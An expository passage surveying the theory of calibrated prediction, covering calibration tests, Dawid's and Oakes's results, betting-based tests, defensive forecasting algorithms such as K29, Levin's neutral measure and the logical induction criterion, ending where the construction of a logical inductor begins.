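# Logical Induction and the Theory of Calibrated Prediction: Defensive Forecasting, Multicalibration and Outcome Indistinguishability

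## How probability forecasts are tested

The theory of calibrated prediction concerns what makes a probability forecast good when nobody can observe the true probability. It began in statistics, where the standard example is the weather forecast, and several research communities have since developed it, mostly separately. In 2005, researchers in game-theoretic probability, which builds probability theory on betting games, published a method called defensive forecasting. In 2016, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of reasoning agents, published logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Theoretical computer scientists added multicalibration in 2018, which requires probabilities to be reliable within many subgroups of a population at once. Outcome indistinguishability followed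 in 2021 and requires that no algorithm of a given kind can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes sampled with the predicted probabilities.

Logical induction, defensive forecasting, multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are all based on the idea that a forecast is good if it passes a set of tests. A test is any procedure that looks for errors in forecasts, and the oldest is calibration.

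### Calibration

One day's weather cannot refute a forecast of a 25% chance of rain, but a judge can compare a few hundred days of forecasts with the outcomes. In this theory, the judge sees only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the forecaster's method or any true probabilities.

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the occasions on which he says p, the event happens about a fraction p of the time. Here is an invented record of 100 days:

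| Forecast of rain | Days with this forecast | Days on which it rained | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The first two rows are in order, and at 80% the forecaster was too sure of rain. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of the field, turn such a table into a single number, the calibration score. One squares the gap between forecast and frequency in each row, weights it by the share of days in that row, and adds up the rows. The score here is 0.1² × 0.2 = 0.002. A forecaster is calibrated in the long run if the score goes to zero as the record grows. (The definition needs forecasts that repeat, so the forecaster has to choose from a fixed list, much as weather services round to one decimal.)

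Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while another says 50% every day. Both have a perfect calibration score of zero, although the average squared error is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A third forecaster, who says 90% on rainy days and 10% on dry days, fails the calibration test but still tells the listener more than the one who always says 50%.

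### Dawid's theorem and the adversary

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid asked what a forecaster should believe about his own calibration. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability. He starts with one probability distribution over everything that might happen, and each day he conditions it on what he has seen so far.

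Suppose a judge picks some of the days to check. The judge may use any rule, even one that depends on the forecast, as long as he decides about each day before its outcome is known. Dawid proved that the forecaster must give probability one to the claim that, if the judge picks infinitely many days, the gap between the frequency of rain on those days and their average forecast shrinks to zero. Picking the days with a forecast near 30% gives ordinary calibration as a special case. The proof treats each day's error, the outcome minus the forecast, as the result of a fair bet, because the forecaster expects it to be zero on average. If the error on the nth selected day is divided by n, the sum of these terms has a variance of at most π²/24, however many days are included. The sum therefore converges, which implies that the average error goes to zero.

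Dawid found the theorem more troubling than comforting. Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each day's maximum temperature in Denver, the value he thinks the temperature is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the temperature turns out higher on 80% of days. Anyone else would conclude that his medians are too low. But under his own distribution, whether the temperature exceeds the median each day is like an independent toss of a fair coin, so the many high temperatures give him no reason to change his next forecast. He must either recalibrate and be incoherent or ignore the evidence.

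Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, accepted the theorem but saw no cause for alarm. He argued that no finite record contradicts a claim about an infinite limit, and that a forecaster with a full distribution has already stated how he would respond to every possible record, so he has no reason to change anything now. Kadane also thought that coherence promises very little. A person who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and of no rain on every even-numbered day is coherent. This defense makes coherence useless as a guide to whom one should believe, and it gives no reason to abandon Dawid's wish for some check against the record.

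Dawid had doubted that a coherent distribution could be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985) proved him right in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Given any coherent forecaster, suppose the probability of rain depends on his forecast x. It is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x if x is greater than ½. A forecast of 30% is then followed by rain 80% of the time, and no forecast matches the frequency of rain that follows it.

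Under Oakes's rule, a forecaster can still come close to calibration, since one who says 51% every day gets rain on 49% of days. Dawid replied in the same year with a harsher rule, under which the event happens if and only if the forecast is below 0.5, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) treats this rule as the standard counter-example. The counter-example works only if the judge separates forecasts just under 0.5 from those at 0.5 or just over it, and defensive forecasting later exploited this condition by admitting only tests that vary continuously with the forecast.

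Such an adversary can be real. Foster and Hart, in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022), describe leaky forecasts, where another agent controls the event and hears the forecast before acting.

### Randomised forecasts and checking rules

Both counter-examples depend on the forecast being available before the outcome is fixed. A deterministic forecaster cannot prevent this, because anyone who knows his rule and the record can work out his next forecast. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) therefore let the forecaster draw his forecast at random. The opponent may know the odds of the draw but does not see the result before choosing the outcome. The forecaster can then bring forecasts and frequencies as close together as he likes, whatever sequence the opponent produces.

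Their 2011 survey contains a short proof. The forecaster predicts rain over a large, fixed number of days, choosing each forecast from the multiples of 1/k. Suppose at first that the opponent must reveal his strategy in advance, including the odds of any coin he tosses but not how it lands. The forecaster can then compute the chance of rain for each day and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/k, which gives him an expected calibration score of at most 1/k against any strategy the opponent reveals. The minimax theorem for zero-sum games then implies that the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that achieves the same bound against every opposing strategy, even if the opponent reveals nothing.

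A forecaster needs little randomness to be calibrated. Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gave an algorithm that chooses only between two neighbouring values, p and p + ε, which amounts to hiding the last digit of the forecast. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report that known randomised methods reduce the calibration error in proportion to 1/√T after T days, and they prove that this rate is tight in general.

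A person with no knowledge of meteorology can follow the 1998 method and produce calibrated forecasts, so a good calibration record is not evidence of knowledge. A judge can set a stricter test by splitting the record into odd and even days and requiring calibration on each half. This test can still miss a simple pattern. If the outcomes repeat the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 forever, a constant forecast of 0.5 is right on average over all days, odd days and even days, even though two zeros are always followed by a 1.

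Foster and Vohra use the term checking rule for a rule that selects days for inspection based on the past record. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003) proved in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* that a forecaster can satisfy any countable collection of such rules at once, on every infinite sequence, even when the judge also sorts the selected days by forecast. A collection is countable if its rules can be written in a list, as can all the rules that computer programs can carry out. The forecaster can therefore ensure that no computable comparison of forecasts with frequencies counts against him in the long run.

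The theorem shows that a far more demanding form of calibration is still achievable, but also that an ignorant forecaster can achieve it. Foster and Vohra note that the guarantee is only retrospective. At some distant date the forecaster will find that his past forecasts were calibrated, but he has no assurance about what comes next. For that he would have to satisfy uncountably many rules. They also present a theorem of Sandroni's, which shows that ignorant forecasters can pass other tests too. If a test gives its verdict after a finite number of days and very probably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then some randomised forecaster who knows nothing will pass it with the same probability, whatever happens.

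### Betting as a test

A gambler can do more than a checking rule, which only selects days, because he also chooses which side to take and how much to stake. Richard von Mises had defined a random sequence as one from which no selection rule can extract a subsequence with a different frequency. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville showed that a sequence can meet this condition and still let a gambler grow rich by varying the direction and size of his bets. *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting* (Shafer, 2007) covers this history and the theory that Shafer and Vladimir Vovk developed from it.

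In their game a player called the sceptic bets against the forecaster. He starts with capital K₀ = 1. On day n the forecaster announces a probability pₙ, which is the price of a share that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The sceptic buys sₙ shares, or sells them if sₙ is negative. Then the outcome yₙ, either 0 or 1, becomes known, and his capital changes to

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

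A gambler who tests forecasts by betting at the odds they imply may never place a bet that could take his capital below zero. If he still multiplies his capital many times over, he has discredited the forecasts.

A sceptic's wealth is evidence against the forecasts because large gains are unlikely if the forecasts are right. If they are the true probabilities, every bet is fair, and a sceptic who starts with 1 has at most a 1/C chance of ever reaching C. The chance of turning 1 into 100 is therefore at most 1%. Ville also proved the converse. For any event to which the forecaster's distribution gives a probability below ε, some betting strategy raises the capital from 1 to above 1/ε whenever that event happens. In an ordinary significance test, a statistician names an improbable event in advance and rejects the theory if it occurs. For every such test, some betting strategy makes a large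 profit whenever the test rejects. Betting requires only the prices announced along the way, so nobody has to say what the forecaster would have predicted if earlier days had gone differently.

The odd-even stream, an example used from here on, is a daily bit that is 1 on 80% of odd days and 20% of even days, with no other pattern. Half of the bits are 1, so a forecaster who says 0.5 every day is calibrated. But a bettor who buys one share at 0.5 on every odd day gains 0.5 on 80% of those days and loses 0.5 on the other 20%, for an average profit of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per share. Selling one share at 0.5 on every even day earns the same average profit.

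This becomes a test in Ville's sense if the bettor stakes a fraction of his capital instead of a fixed sum. Suppose he starts with 1 and on each odd day spends half his capital on shares priced at 0.5. A win multiplies his capital by 1.5 and a loss halves it. After 25 odd days with 20 ones and 5 zeros, in any order, he holds 1.5²⁰ × 0.5⁵, or about 104. If the true probability were 0.5, his chance of ever reaching that much would be under 1%. The same bettor has no edge against a forecaster who says 0.8 on odd days and 0.2 on even days, because at a price of 0.8 he gains 0.2 per share four times out of five and loses 0.8 the fifth time.

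Calibration checks, checking rules and bets all multiply each day's error, yₙ − pₙ, by a number and add up the results. A weighting is the rule that sets this number, based on the context and sometimes on the forecast. A checking rule uses only the weights 0 and 1, while a bettor's weight is the number of shares, which can be positive or negative.

### Why the tests have to be bounded

So far the bettor has needed only a calendar. Suppose instead that he has unlimited computing power and the forecasts concern mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who has not computed this digit is uncertain about it, but can find it by calculation alone because it follows from the definition of π, whereas learning how a hidden coin fell requires looking at it. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one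 knows but that one has not yet computed or proved is called logical uncertainty.

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a digit of π. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because every statement implies a mathematical truth, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. L. J. Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, recognized that this is absurd in practice. Hacking takes up his example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

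The sensible forecast for "the nth digit of π is a 7", for large n and with no known shortcut, is about 10%. A bettor with unlimited computing power can calculate each digit, buy at 0.10 when it is a 7, and make 0.90 a share without risk. He can also profit from any other forecaster who has not done the calculation, so his profits do not separate careful reasoners from careless ones. A bettor with limited computing power who cannot predict the digits makes no money on average at 10%, but still makes plenty from a forecaster who says 50%. The theories treated here therefore use bounded tests, which are limited in computing power, for example to a fixed class of functions or to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size). The bettors in logical induction are polynomial-time programs.

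A test can be hard to pass even when its computing time is limited. Foster and Vohra describe a 2009 result by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that uses such a test. It reads the sequence of bits as a number followed by a list of its factors, and fails any forecaster who did not give high probability to a correct list when one appears. Checking a factorisation is quick, and the test runs in time proportional to the length of the record. But a forecaster who does not know the source of the bits can be sure of passing only if he can factor large numbers, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Sandroni's all-purpose ignorant forecaster exists, but he may need far more computing power than the test.

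### Online and batch

The games described above take place in the online setting, where forecasts are made one after another and an adversary may choose the outcomes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the usual order of play, in which the forecaster sees a context, such as today's weather map or the date, then announces a probability, and then learns the outcome. Perdomo and Recht allow the outcome to depend on the forecast. A guarantee in this setting holds for every possible sequence and is about the accumulated record. They stress that it does not rely on the separate assumption that the future will resemble the past.

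In the batch setting, a learner builds a predictor from a sample of cases with their outcomes, and the predictor has to do well on fresh cases assumed to come from the same distribution. Dawid's 1982 example is a diagnostic system that statisticians tune on one set of patients and apply to new ones. No adversary reacts to the predictions, so the predictor does not need to randomise. The difficulty is that the sample may be too small to show how the predictor errs on some part of the population. In the batch version of the odd-even stream, each case is a day drawn at random, with its parity as the context. The constant prediction 0.5 is calibrated over the whole population, but it differs from the actual frequency by 0.3 on both odd and even days.

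## Defensive forecasting: choosing the probability that no bettor can beat

On the odd-even stream, a bettor who knows whether the day is odd or even makes money from a forecaster who says 0.5 every day, but not from one who says 0.8 on odd days and 0.2 on even days. Vovk and colleagues showed in 2005 that a forecaster can avoid losing money without knowing how the stream works, provided he knows how the bettor is going to bet. He can then pick a probability at which the bettor gains nothing, whatever the outcome.

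### The game and the theorem

In the betting game described earlier, the forecaster announced a probability and the sceptic then chose his stake. Vovk and colleagues reverse the order. On day n:

1. Reality, the player who chooses the outcomes, announces the context xₙ.
2. The sceptic announces a function Sₙ. For every price p from 0 to 1, Sₙ(p) is the number of shares he will buy at that price, and a negative number means that he sells.
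3. The forecaster announces pₙ.
4. Reality announces the outcome yₙ, either 0 or 1, and the sceptic's capital becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + Sₙ(pₙ)(yₙ − pₙ).

The function Sₙ must be continuous, so a tiny change in the price cannot cause a jump in the number of shares. The theorem states that the forecaster can then ensure K₀ ≥ K₁ ≥ K₂ ≥ …, which means the sceptic's capital never grows. It assumes nothing about Reality, the player who sees the forecast before choosing the outcome and may try to make the forecasts fail.

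The forecaster can always announce a price at which the sceptic gains nothing. If Sₙ(p) = 0 at some price, the forecaster announces that price and the sceptic makes no bet. If there is no such price, Sₙ has the same sign everywhere, because by the intermediate value theorem a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. If Sₙ is always positive, the forecaster says 1, and the sceptic pays 1 for shares that can never be worth more than 1. If Sₙ is always negative, the forecaster says 0, and the sceptic gives away shares that may cost him 1 each.

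For example, a sceptic who buys 0.6 − p shares at price p thinks that any price below 0.6 is too low and any price above it is too high, so the forecaster announces 0.6, at which the sceptic buys nothing.

The sceptic reveals his plans, which no real bettor would do, because he stands for a test that a judge has fixed in advance. The test is often a computer program, which the forecaster can run before he commits to a number.

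Dawid's counter-example, in which the event happens if and only if the forecast is below 0.5, shows why continuity matters. A sceptic who buys one share at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price earns at least 0.5 a day. The number of shares he buys jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero, so the forecaster has no safe price. If his bet varied continuously with the price, it would have to be zero at some price near 0.5. Vovk and colleagues show that a forecaster who defends himself against a rich mixture of continuous sceptics will, under Dawid's rule, give forecasts that approach 0.5, some just below it and some at or above it. Every forecast below 0.5 is too low and every other forecast is too high, but nobody who reads the forecasts to a finite number of decimals can detect this.

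### From a law of probability to K29

The theorem turns any test a continuous bettor can carry out into a forecasting method. Vovk and colleagues begin with the strong law of large numbers, which implies that the average error, the mean of yₙ − pₙ, should go to zero. A sceptic can test this by buying εKₙ₋₁ shares every day, where ε is a small positive number. If his capital never exceeds C, the average error after n days is at most ln C/(εn) + ε. He therefore grows rich if the forecasts stay too low by clearly more than ε.

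The forecaster can defend against this sceptic by saying 1 every day, because the sceptic wants to buy at every price and forecasts of 1 are never too low. This no longer works if there is a second sceptic who sells instead of buying. In the limit of small ε, a forecaster who faces both says 1 if the outcomes so far add up to more than his forecasts and 0 if they add up to less. His total error then never exceeds 1 in absolute value. Vovk and colleagues admit that these forecasts are uninteresting. The forecasts satisfy the law better than true probabilities would, because the total error of a forecaster who says 50% for a fair coin tends to grow in absolute value.

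More useful forecasts require a sceptic who bets differently at different prices. Let I(p) be a continuous function that equals 1 at a chosen value and falls to 0 outside a narrow interval around it. A sceptic who buys εI(p)Kₙ₋₁ shares bets only when the forecast is close to that value, so he tests calibration there. Vovk and colleagues split the capital among many such sceptics, both buyers and sellers, whose intervals cover the range from 0 to 1. Their combined bet is still continuous in p, and a forecaster who defeats it is calibrated near every value he uses often.

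With very small ε and bell-shaped bumps, the mixture simplifies to

Sₙ(p) = Σ K(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ), summed over all earlier days i,

where K(p, pᵢ) = exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/4σ²). For each candidate p, the forecaster adds up his past errors, with large weights for days when he said something close to p and almost none for other days. A positive sum means that his forecasts near p have been too low. He looks for a p at which the sum is zero, and if there is none he says 1 or 0, according to the sign. This is the K29 algorithm. It adapts a proof of the weak law of large numbers that Kolmogorov published in 1929.

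The function K is a kernel, a measure of similarity that equals the inner product of two feature vectors. To use the context x, the forecaster replaces K with a kernel that compares pairs (p, x), so past errors count most when both the forecast and the context resemble today's.

Vovk and colleagues tested K29 on artificial data, finding each zero by halving the interval from 0 to 1 ten times. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which stays close to the frequency of ones so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts rose again but stayed around 0.5 for a while on the way up. K29 therefore adapts to a change it has no model of, but three stretches of artificial data are weak evidence of how well it forecasts in practice.

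### A general algorithm and its error bound

Perdomo and Recht present the method without any betting. The judge chooses a function F(x, p, y) whose value is a list of numbers, one for each quantity that should average out to zero. Let Eₜ be the sum of these lists over the first t days. The algorithm has one rule: choose pₜ so that, for every possible outcome y,

F(xₜ, pₜ, y) · Eₜ₋₁ ≤ 0.

In geometric terms, Eₜ₋₁ is an arrow that records the accumulated error, and the rule ensures that today's error never points in the same direction. Writing Fₜ for today's error, the squared length of the new total is

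‖Eₜ‖² = ‖Eₜ₋₁‖² + 2 Fₜ · Eₜ₋₁ + ‖Fₜ‖².

The middle term is zero or negative. If no error is longer than M, the squared length of the total grows by at most M² a day. After T days it is at most M²T, so the total has length at most M√T and the average error at most M/√T. With M = 1, the average error has length at most 0.01 after 10,000 days.

The derivation assumes that a suitable pₜ exists. Perdomo and Recht mostly use errors of the form F = (y − p)Φ(x, p), where Φ is a list of features that vary continuously with p. The condition is then (y − pₜ)Sₜ(pₜ) ≤ 0, where Sₜ(p) = Φ(xₜ, p) · Eₜ₋₁. The left side is the sceptic's gain in the 2005 game, so the intermediate value theorem guarantees that a suitable forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster first checks the endpoints. If Sₜ(1) ≥ 0, he forecasts 1. If not, and Sₜ(0) ≤ 0, he forecasts 0. Otherwise Sₜ is positive at 0 and negative at 1,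 and he repeatedly halves the interval until he finds an approximate zero, which is good enough. The work per day is roughly proportional to the number of features, because he only has to store the running total.

One run of the algorithm covers many tests at once. If the errors are weighted by a linear combination of the features with coefficients v, the average weighted error is at most ‖v‖M/√T. Perdomo and Recht use this bound to link defensive forecasting to outcome indistinguishability. To get two guarantees together, the forecaster can join their lists of features into one. With a kernel he can use infinitely many features, because the algorithm needs only their inner products. But he then has to compare each candidate forecast with every past day, so each forecast takes more computation as the record grows.

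### The odd-even stream

Suppose a judge asks only for small average errors on odd days and on even days. One feature is 1 on odd days and 0 on even days, and the other is the reverse. Neither depends on the forecast, so Sₜ(p) is the same for every p. It equals the sum of the past errors on days with the same parity as today. The forecaster forecasts 1 if this sum is zero or positive, and 0 if it is negative.

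On the first odd day the sum is zero, so he says 1. If the bit is 1, the sum stays at zero and he says 1 again on the next odd day. If it is 0, the sum falls to −1 and he says 0 next time, after which a 1 brings the sum back to zero and a 0 leaves it at −1. He is simply repeating the bit from the previous odd day, and on even days he does the same with the previous even day. His total error on each parity is always 0 or −1, which is far better than the general bound requires. In the long run his record looks like this:

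| Day and forecast | Share of all days | Frequency of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd, says 100% | 40% | 80% |
| Odd, says 0% | 10% | 80% |
| Even, says 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Even, says 0% | 40% | 20% |

His average forecast matches the frequency of ones on both odd days (80%) and even days (20%), so he passes both tests. But on the days when he says 100%, the bit is 1 only 68% of the time, and when he says 0%, it is 1 on 32% of days. His average squared error is 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the forecaster who says 50% every day and 0.16 for the one who says 80% on odd days and 20% on even days.

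A sceptic could make 0.32 a share on average by selling whenever the forecast is 1 and buying whenever it is 0. This bet depends on the forecast, so the two parity features do not include it. Calibration always involves such bets, because it checks the errors separately for each forecast value.

If the judge adds the forecast itself as a feature, separately for odd and even days, the sceptic's function on an odd day becomes Sₜ(p) = A + Bp. Here A is the sum of past errors on odd days, and B is the sum of those errors, each multiplied by that day's forecast. If A = 1 and B = −2, the function is zero at p = 0.5, so the forecaster has a reason to choose a probability other than 0 or 1.

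On this stream, the extra feature is enough to lead the forecaster to the right answer. Each feature list now has length at most √2, so the average error and the average of error times forecast both go to zero. An odd day's bit is 1 with probability 0.8 whatever he forecasts, so his odd-day forecasts must average 0.8 in the long run, and their squares must average 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Numbers whose average square equals the square of their average have no spread, so nearly all of his odd-day forecasts end up close to 0.8. By the same argument, nearly all of his even-day forecasts end up close to 0.2.

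Other streams need more features. An indicator that is 1 only when the forecast is exactly 0.3, for example, would test calibration at that value, but it is discontinuous, so the theorem does not cover it. Perdomo and Recht use a kernel that covers every weighting of the forecast whose slope is at most 1. The total weighted error then grows no faster than a constant times √T for all these weightings at once, a property called smooth calibration.

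### Levin's neutral measure

The idea of choosing a forecast to suit the test predates the 2005 theorem. Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces it to a footnote in a 1976 paper by Leonid Levin on the definition of randomness. Levin considered forecasting an entire infinite sequence at once, with a probability distribution P over all such sequences. A test assigns each sequence a number that measures the evidence it provides against P. The average of this number under P must be at most 1, so the number, like a sceptic's capital, is unlikely to be large if P is right. Levin proved that if the test satisfies a weak form of continuity in P, there is some P for which the number is at most 1 for every sequence.

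For a single yes-or-no event, the argument is the 2005 proof in another form. One set contains the prices at which the sceptic does not gain if the event happens, and a second contains those at which he does not gain if it does not. Every price is in at least one of these sets, because a fair bet cannot gain under both outcomes. The first set contains the price 1 and the second contains the price 0, so neither is empty. Both sets contain their limit points, and an interval cannot be split into two separate, non-empty sets of this kind, so some price belongs to both, and at that price the sceptic cannot gain. For more than two outcomes, Levin used a theorem about simplexes by Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) reproduces his proof.

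There is also a universal test, which is at least as strong as every other test in its class, up to a constant factor. Applying Levin's lemma to it gives a "neutral" distribution, under which every sequence counts as random, so a forecaster who used this distribution could never be refuted. But Peter Gács later proved that, under his definition of such tests, no program can compute a neutral distribution, or even approximate its values from one side.

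The game version gives up this universality for a method that a computer can run. Akimichi Takemura first proved a form of it in 2004, for forecasts made one at a time. In Vovk's account, every computable test of this kind has a computable forecasting strategy whose forecasts are ideal only for that test. The forecaster therefore has to know which test he faces. Foster and Vohra had achieved calibration with randomised forecasts, working independently of Levin.

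### Random rounding and the cost of fixed precision

Vovk shows that the forecaster can also handle a sceptic whose bets are discontinuous in the forecast, provided the forecaster may draw his forecast at random after the sceptic announces his betting function. As in Foster and Vohra's method, Reality knows the probabilities used in the draw but not its result.

The proof replaces the sceptic's function with a continuous one. At each price, Vovk substitutes a weighted average of the bets at a few nearby prices, with weights that vary continuously with the price. After a tiny correction, the earlier theorem gives a price p* at which the new sceptic gains nothing. The forecaster announces one of the nearby prices instead of p*, drawn at random with the weights at p* as probabilities. The original sceptic's expected gain is then as small as the forecaster likes. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster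 needs at most two prices, and they can be as close together as he wants.

The same sceptic buys one share when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one when it is 0.5 or above. If the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.4999 and 0.5, the sceptic's expected gain is ½(y − 0.4999) + ½(0.5 − y) = 0.00005, whether the outcome y is 0 or 1.

The sceptic could still win by luck. To separate luck from bad forecasting, Vovk lets the forecaster bet against the random number generator at the odds of the draw. The forecaster can bet so that the sceptic's capital never exceeds the forecaster's by more than a small fixed factor. If the sceptic grows rich, the forecaster does too, so the sceptic's gains show only that the draws were not properly random.

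The sceptic's remaining gain in the coin-toss example is half the distance between the two prices, so the forecaster has to keep reducing this distance. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, considers a forecaster who cannot, because the forecasts he may draw always lie at least Δ apart. Reality sees the odds of the draw and chooses outcome 0 if a forecast above 0.5 is more likely than not, and outcome 1 otherwise. A sceptic who sells one share when the forecast is above 0.5 and buys one when it is 0.5 or below then expects to gain at least Δ/2 a day.

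V'yugin uses this gain to prove a lower bound on calibration error. The bound concerns two sums of forecast errors, one over days with forecasts above 0.5 and one over the other days, each divided by the total number of days. At least one of the two results is infinitely often about 0.25Δ or larger in absolute value. The sceptic can also make his capital grow without limit, as long as he uses part of it to bet against any failure of the random number generator. The positive theorem for randomised forecasts therefore requires ever finer precision.

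For forecasts in whole percentages, Δ is 0.01 and the bound is 0.0025. This hardly matters for a weather forecast, but it matters more in theory because a sceptic who reinvests his profits can turn even this small advantage into unlimited wealth. An upper bound from Perdomo and Recht has a similar form. They run the kernel version and round each forecast at random to a neighbouring point on a grid. If the grid is fixed, part of the average error shrinks as the record grows, but another part stays proportional to the spacing. To make both parts shrink, they use a finer grid for longer records, with about T^(1/3) points for T days. The average error at each grid point then falls roughly as 1/T^(1/3).

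### What the forecasts know about the future

A defensive forecaster has no model of the weather or whatever else he is forecasting. He chooses each probability to offset his past errors. Perdomo and Recht recommend the method, though they themselves raise the obvious objection that this resembles cooking the books.

Their most extreme example concerns quantiles. Suppose a forecaster must announce a river level each day so that the actual level is at or below his figure on 90% of days. He keeps track of the share of days on which it was. If the share is 90% or less, he announces the highest level the river could possibly reach. Otherwise he announces a level so low that the river is always above it. After T days the share is within 0.9/(T − 1) of the target. He never has to look at the river, because he knows in advance whether its level will be at or below his figure.

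Perdomo and Recht reply that the forecaster passed the tests the judge specified, so if his forecasts are useless, the judge specified the wrong tests. In the river example, the judge could also require a 90% share within each group of days with similar forecasts. The trick would then fail, because the share would be 100% on the days when he forecast the highest possible figure. Perdomo and Recht give an algorithm that meets such conditions, although it has to randomise and requires that the outcomes not be concentrated too sharply around single values.

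A judge can also compare the forecaster with experts who may know more about the river than he does. Given the daily forecasts of N experts, another version of the algorithm keeps its average squared error over T days at most ln N/(2T) above the best expert's, which is about 0.0035 for 1,000 experts and 1,000 days. The forecaster therefore does almost as well as an expert who understands the river, without knowing in advance which one that is. If none of the experts understands it, he may do no better than they do.

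This answers the objection that the forecasts must be empty, but the judge still has the hard task of choosing the features. On the odd-even stream, the algorithm could find 0.8 and 0.2 because the judge had included parity among the features. A judge who asked only for calibration would have had to accept a forecast of 0.5 every day. The judge can't rely on the standard laws of probability instead, because, as Vovk notes, they are often too weak to produce interesting forecasts.

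These guarantees all concern the accumulated record, but Perdomo and Recht also prove one for new cases, assuming that all cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The forecaster runs the algorithm once through a sample of n cases, which produces a slightly different prediction rule at each step, and then picks one of these n rules at random for each new case. The expected weighted error on a new case is then no larger than the bound on the average error over the sample. For the feature-based algorithm, this bound shrinks as 1/√n.

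## Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

A defensive forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. In mathematics, a proof or refutation may take centuries, and some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, so a bet on them never pays out. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting game but change how the judge values open bets. Their forecaster must also withstand every efficient bettor at once, without being told in advance which ones matter.

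### Sentences as shares

Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Every day the forecaster sets a price between 0 and 1 for each share, and this price is the forecaster's probability that the sentence is true. The sequence of daily price lists is called a market.

New information comes from the deductive process, a program that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never removes a sentence from the list. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same theory, compares the process to a theorem prover for a trusted set of axioms. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

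A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". A world that contradicts the axioms can stay plausible for a long time, until the list contains enough sentences to rule it out.

A trader is a program that produces a strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. For each sentence it trades, the strategy has a formula that uses the prices up to and including day n to calculate how many shares to buy, with a negative number meaning a sale. The formula may use prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maxima and a form of division that cannot divide by zero. The number of shares therefore varies continuously with the prices, as it did for the sceptics in defensive forecasting.

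A trader can make money without any information about whether a sentence is true. One example trader in the 2016 paper compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ", buys the cheaper one and sells the other. It makes money whenever the two prices differ.

### The criterion

A trader's holdings on day n have a value in each world that is plausible on that day, and these values usually differ. Each share is worth 1 if its sentence is true in that world and 0 if it is false, and the trader's cash, which may be negative, is added to the total. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these values, over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor.

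Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 0.5 every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence appears on the list on day 10. After nine purchases, the sentence is still false in some plausible world, so the trader's value there is −4.5, the lowest it ever reaches. From day 10 on, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world, so after n days the trader is ahead by 0.5n, which grows without limit.

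A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least 10.

The upper bound applies to the most favourable plausible world, which need not be the real one, whereas Ville's gambler has to win on outcomes that actually occur. For example, a trader can buy one share of a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute when its price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on, never spending more than 1 in total. If the price went to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares. Some plausible world always makes the sentence true, so the trader would exploit the market without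 ever receiving a payment. The price therefore cannot go to zero, and by the same argument with sales it cannot go to 1.

The criterion places no condition on any single day. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it would still satisfy the criterion, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day.

### Finding prices against one trader

The main theorem states that for every deductive process, some program computes a market that satisfies the criterion. The proof builds this program from three parts.

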